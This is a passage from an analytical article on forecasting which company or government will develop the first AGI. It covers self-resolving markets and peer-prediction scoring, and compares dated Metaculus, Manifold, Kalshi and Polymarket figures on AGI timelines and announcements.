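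Prelec and two colleagues later used the same two questions to find correct answers. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes. Those who know better expect many others to get it wrong, so "no" is more common than the group predicts. Choosing the surprisingly common answer beat majority voting on this kind of question. This would work for AGI only if some panelists knew who will be first and knew that the others didn't, which is plausible a month before an announcement but not ten years before.

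### Self-resolving markets

In 2023, Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen described a self-resolving market in which people forecast one after another, seeing all earlier forecasts. After every forecast the market has a small chance of closing, say 1 in 20, so nobody knows who will be last. When it closes, the organiser uses the last forecast as a substitute for the outcome and pays earlier forecasters according to how much they moved the market towards that forecast. The last few people get a fixed fee, because too few forecasts come after theirs.

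Suppose the market gives Lab A 30% and a forecaster raises this to 40%. If the last forecast is *r*, her score is:

*r* × ln(0.40/0.30) + (1 − *r*) × ln(0.60/0.70)

If the last forecast in the market is 45%, she scores +0.045. If later forecasters disagree with her and the market ends at 30%, she scores −0.022. The same formula would give her an ordinary log score if *r* were 1 for a win by Lab A and 0 for a loss.

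The last forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts and has some information of her own, so her forecast should be the best available when the market closes. Unlike reciprocal scoring, this gives the engineer a reason to reveal what she knows, provided that later forecasters believe her. The researchers proved that, among ideal forecasters, nobody gains by lying if everyone expects the others to be honest. Real forecasters might expect something else. If everyone thinks the market will end near 30% because it has always been near 30%, they have a reason to keep it there.

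The economist John Maynard Keynes made a similar criticism of the stock market in 1936. He compared it to a newspaper contest in which readers won by choosing the faces that other readers would find prettiest. Forecasters who never see an outcome could similarly learn to follow fashionable opinions about AI. With ordinary scoring, they eventually lose points if those opinions turn out to be wrong, but in a self-resolving market they may never lose them.

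An organiser can measure this danger on questions that do resolve, such as those about public rankings. She could split the panel randomly into two groups, rewarding the first for matching the second's median and the second for predicting the real result. If the first group is clearly less accurate after several rounds, the other panellists' opinion is a poor substitute for the outcome. For the AGI question, the form should ask each panellist for her own probability for each company and her prediction of the other group's median. The reward depends on the prediction, but the organiser should publish the panellist's own probability as the forecast. When the two differ, the panellist can explain what she thinks the others have missed.

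## Reading the current forecasts of who will be first

Metaculus asks who will develop the first AGI. Manifold has asked who will be the first to reveal it and, in a separate market, who would lead the race at the end of 2025. The table lists their figures by date. Manifold's question about revealing AGI groups OpenAI and Microsoft into one answer.

| Date | Question | Alphabet (Google) | OpenAI | Anthropic | All other answers | People |
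|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2025 | Reveal first, Manifold | 20% | 31% | 16% | 33% | 51 |
| April 2025 | Lead at the end of 2025, Manifold | 17% | 32% | 14% | 36% | 43 |
| Late October 2025 | Develop first, Metaculus | 32.7% | 23.2% | 18.0% | 26.1% | 58 |
| Early November 2025 | Develop first, Metaculus | 34.6% | 21.2% | 18.2% | 26.0% | 61 |
| About 20 November 2025 | Develop first, Metaculus | 35.2% | 21.5% | 17.7% | 25.6% | 61 |
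| 24 November 2025 | Reveal first, Manifold | 24% | 29% | 12% | 36% | 60 |
| 7 June 2026 | Develop first, Metaculus | 33.1% | 21.6% | 26.4% | 18.9% | 78 |

No company has a probability above 35.2% in any row. Even if these forecasts are well calibrated, the favourite is about twice as likely to lose as to win. The favourite also depends on the question, since in late November 2025 Alphabet led on Metaculus and OpenAI led on Manifold.

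### How firm the Metaculus figures are

Between late November and June, Anthropic gained 8.7 points and passed OpenAI, whose figure hardly changed. Alphabet lost 2.1 points and the remaining answers lost 6.7, so most of Anthropic's gain came from outside the top three.

Seventeen new people forecast on the question in that time. If the published figure were a plain average and the first 61 forecasters had not changed their forecasts, the newcomers would have had to give Anthropic 58% on average. That is implausibly high, so probably some early forecasters raised their forecasts for Anthropic, or the extra weight that Metaculus gives to recent forecasts raised the figure.

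Alphabet led Anthropic by 6.7 points in June, but only 78 people answered, and a different 78 could have put Anthropic first. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on that lead would be at least six points either way.

By 26 October 2026, Metaculus had 98 forecasters on the question. If the 20 newcomers gave Anthropic an average of 27 points more than Alphabet, they would have put Anthropic ahead even if nobody else changed their forecast. The June figures also predate the release of GPT-6 Astra in September and OpenAI's pause in training its latest models, which the Associated Press reported later that month. The release is a reason to raise OpenAI's chance, and the pause is a reason to lower it. The live question is therefore a better source for a current figure than the June numbers.

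### What the date questions add

Metaculus users have forecast the arrival of weakly general AI ever since Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked them for a date. About 1,800 people have now answered, and about 1,900 have answered the question on general AI. Their median dates have moved a lot:

| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
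|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The August 2025 figure comes from Metaculus and the February one from Longterm Wiki, which keeps dated copies of pages it cites. The last row could be from October or from 26 July, the date a search index gives for the same list of forecasts. October is more likely, because the question on weakly general AI had gained 65 comments since 20 June. A July date would mean it gained them in about five weeks, after gaining 52 in the previous eight months or so.

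Until June, the median forecast date for weakly general AI was moving away faster than time was passing. Over the next four months, it came more than nine months closer, and the median date for general AI came more than two years closer. Several major models came out in that period, but the medians don't show which news changed forecasters' minds.

In the October forecast, a quarter of the probability for weakly general AI fell before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Some of that probability is probably left over from forecasters who haven't updated their predictions. But because the question uses the date a system was first publicly described, some forecasters may also think that a system already announced, such as Astra, will turn out to meet the criteria. If they are right, the first weakly general AI has already been announced, but nobody has run the tests to confirm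 it.

Earlier AGI dates should slightly favour today's leaders. In the example above where company C speeds up after two years, company A had a 31.6% chance of being first with a median of 6.5 years. Moving the median to four years, roughly the time from October 2026 to November 2030, raises A's chance to 32.5%. The new date alone would not justify raising Alphabet's or OpenAI's chance by ten points this autumn.

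The October medians may already be out of date. In November 2026, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people had reconsidered their timelines after a report from inside Anthropic by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. He puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks many of these people were catching up with evidence they should have used months earlier. If Metaculus users are equally slow, their dates will keep moving after the news that justified the change.

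### Building AGI and revealing it

Metaculus also asks how many hours will pass between the first AGI coming online and the public hearing of it, according to the consensus of historians 50 years later. In late October 2025, the median forecast among 65 forecasters was 1,334 hours, or about eight weeks. They put a 25% chance on a delay of more than 5,621 hours, or nearly eight months. If two laboratories reach AGI only a few months apart, a delay that long could mean the public hears of the second one first.

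This could explain some of the difference between Metaculus and Manifold in November 2025, but Manifold's fallback clause, which picks a leader if nobody has built AGI by 2030, probably matters more. At the end of October 2025, Metaculus users gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2028 and a 50% chance by June 2033. That suggests roughly a 30% chance by the end of 2029, which could leave about a 70% chance that the fallback clause decides the Manifold market.

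Suppose the Manifold traders accepted that 30% and also agreed with Metaculus about who would be first if AGI arrived in time. Their prices would then imply that, if AGI didn't arrive in time, OpenAI and Microsoft had a 32% chance of being judged closest and Google had 19%. Those beliefs are possible, but it would be strange to favor Google if AGI arrived in time and OpenAI if it didn't, so the two groups probably disagreed about the companies too.

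The Manifold prices from April 2025 also suggest that traders relied heavily on who was ahead at the time. One market covered the next nine months and the other ran to the end of 2029, yet the prices for Google, Anthropic and xAI each differed by only two or three points from one market to the other. OpenAI and Microsoft together had 38% in the shorter market and 31% in the longer one. If the lead changes as often as recent rankings suggest, traders should have been much less sure about the market that ran four years longer.

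### Why announcement prices are not odds of building AGI

Kalshi, Polymarket and some Manifold markets ask whether a company will say that it has AGI.

| Date | Who announces AGI | Source of the price | Deadline and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably late 2025 | OpenAI | The Information, for Kalshi and Polymarket | End of 2026: 11% to 15% |
| 10 March 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI or Google DeepMind, each priced separately | Manifold | End of 2026: 12%, 11%, 11% and 10% |
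| 3 April 2026 | OpenAI | Solflare, for Kalshi | End of 2026: 15%; 2027: 26%; 2029: 44% |
| 3 June 2026 | OpenAI | ClearMarket, for Polymarket | End of 2026: 12% |
| 8 June 2026 | Any company | Solflare, for Kalshi | End of 2028: 64%; 2029: 71%; 2030: 73% |

Kalshi's traders gave OpenAI a 44% chance of announcing AGI by the end of 2029, while Metaculus users gave it a 21.6% chance of developing AGI first, at any time. Both figures can be right, because announcing AGI by a certain date and developing it first are different events. A reader who took 44% as OpenAI's chance of being first would overestimate the Metaculus forecast by a factor of about two.

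Several companies can announce AGI, and OpenAI's contract pays even if OpenAI announces last. Its chance of being first, if any company announces by the end of 2029, therefore can't be calculated by dividing its 44% by the 71% for any company, which would give 62%. If the two prices are comparable despite being two months apart, they imply only that OpenAI has at most a 44% chance of announcing first by then, and that there is at least a 27% chance that another company announces and OpenAI doesn't.

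The prices don't measure when AGI will arrive either. In June 2026, traders put the chance of an announcement by the end of 2028 at 64%, while Metaculus users gave general AI only a 25% chance of arriving by 20 March 2029. The traders' figure is closer to the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI, which had a median of June 2028. Some of the gap may come from differences between the two crowds, but a company can also claim AGI years before it has a system that meets the harder definition.

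The prices for later deadlines are also odd. They imply a 33% chance per year of a first announcement through the end of 2028, falling to 19% in 2029 and 7% in 2030 if nobody has announced by then. This decline fits poorly with most people's expectation that AI will keep improving. Traders may think that a company willing to make the claim will make it soon, or they may not want to tie up money in the longer contracts.

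The price of Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI by the end of 2026 hardly fell as the deadline approached. If the chance of an announcement had been the same every month, a price of 11% to 15% at the start of the year should have dropped to between 6.5% and 9% by 3 June, but it was still 12%. Traders may have become more confident of an announcement, or too few may have cared enough to correct the price. Struct puts the contract's total volume at $78,000 from 504 traders, while Polymarket's contract on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June had drawn $1.82 million.

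On Manifold, the four companies were within two percentage points of one another in March 2026. In November 2025, Manifold's market on revealing AGI had given OpenAI and Microsoft almost three times xAI's probability of being first. Ten traders are too few for us to explain the difference with any confidence.

### Companies, governments and China

The forecasts for which type of organisation will be first have hardly changed in two years. MaxR's question on for-profit corporations stood at 89% with 125 forecasters in October 2024, and at 87% with 129 in October 2026. The question on government projects went from 10% with 90 forecasters to 11% with 97. Earlier forecasters can update their answers without changing the number of forecasters, but the small number of new forecasters in such an eventful period suggests that many of the answers are old.

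The 11% for governments also fits poorly with another forecast. In October 2026, the median date among 91 Metaculus users for the launch of an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes was February 2028, more than two and a half years before the median date for general AI. Both forecasts could be right if the project paid private companies to do the work, or started too late to catch up with them. But the launch forecast also includes old answers, since a quarter of its probability was on dates before 10 July 2026, which had already passed.

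Forecasters give governments a slightly better chance of being first to transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, than of being first to AGI. In July 2025, Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) had for-profit groups at 76% and governments at 15%, compared with 90% and 11% for AGI. The six answers on transformative AI added up to 106%, so the gap between the two for-profit figures is really slightly wider than 14 points.

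In April 2026, a Manifold market with 88 traders gave a 67% chance that AGI will come from a company that mainly sells its models over an API. The market's examples of such companies, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had a combined 81.1% on Metaculus in June. Much of the difference could come from the dispute over what these companies' main products are.

None of these questions gives a usable figure for China. Manifold's market on China and the US can't show which country is ahead, and it had only three traders in May 2026. The Metaculus figures from June put the upper limit for Chinese developers at 18.9%, the total for everyone other than Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI. That total also includes every other company, university and government.
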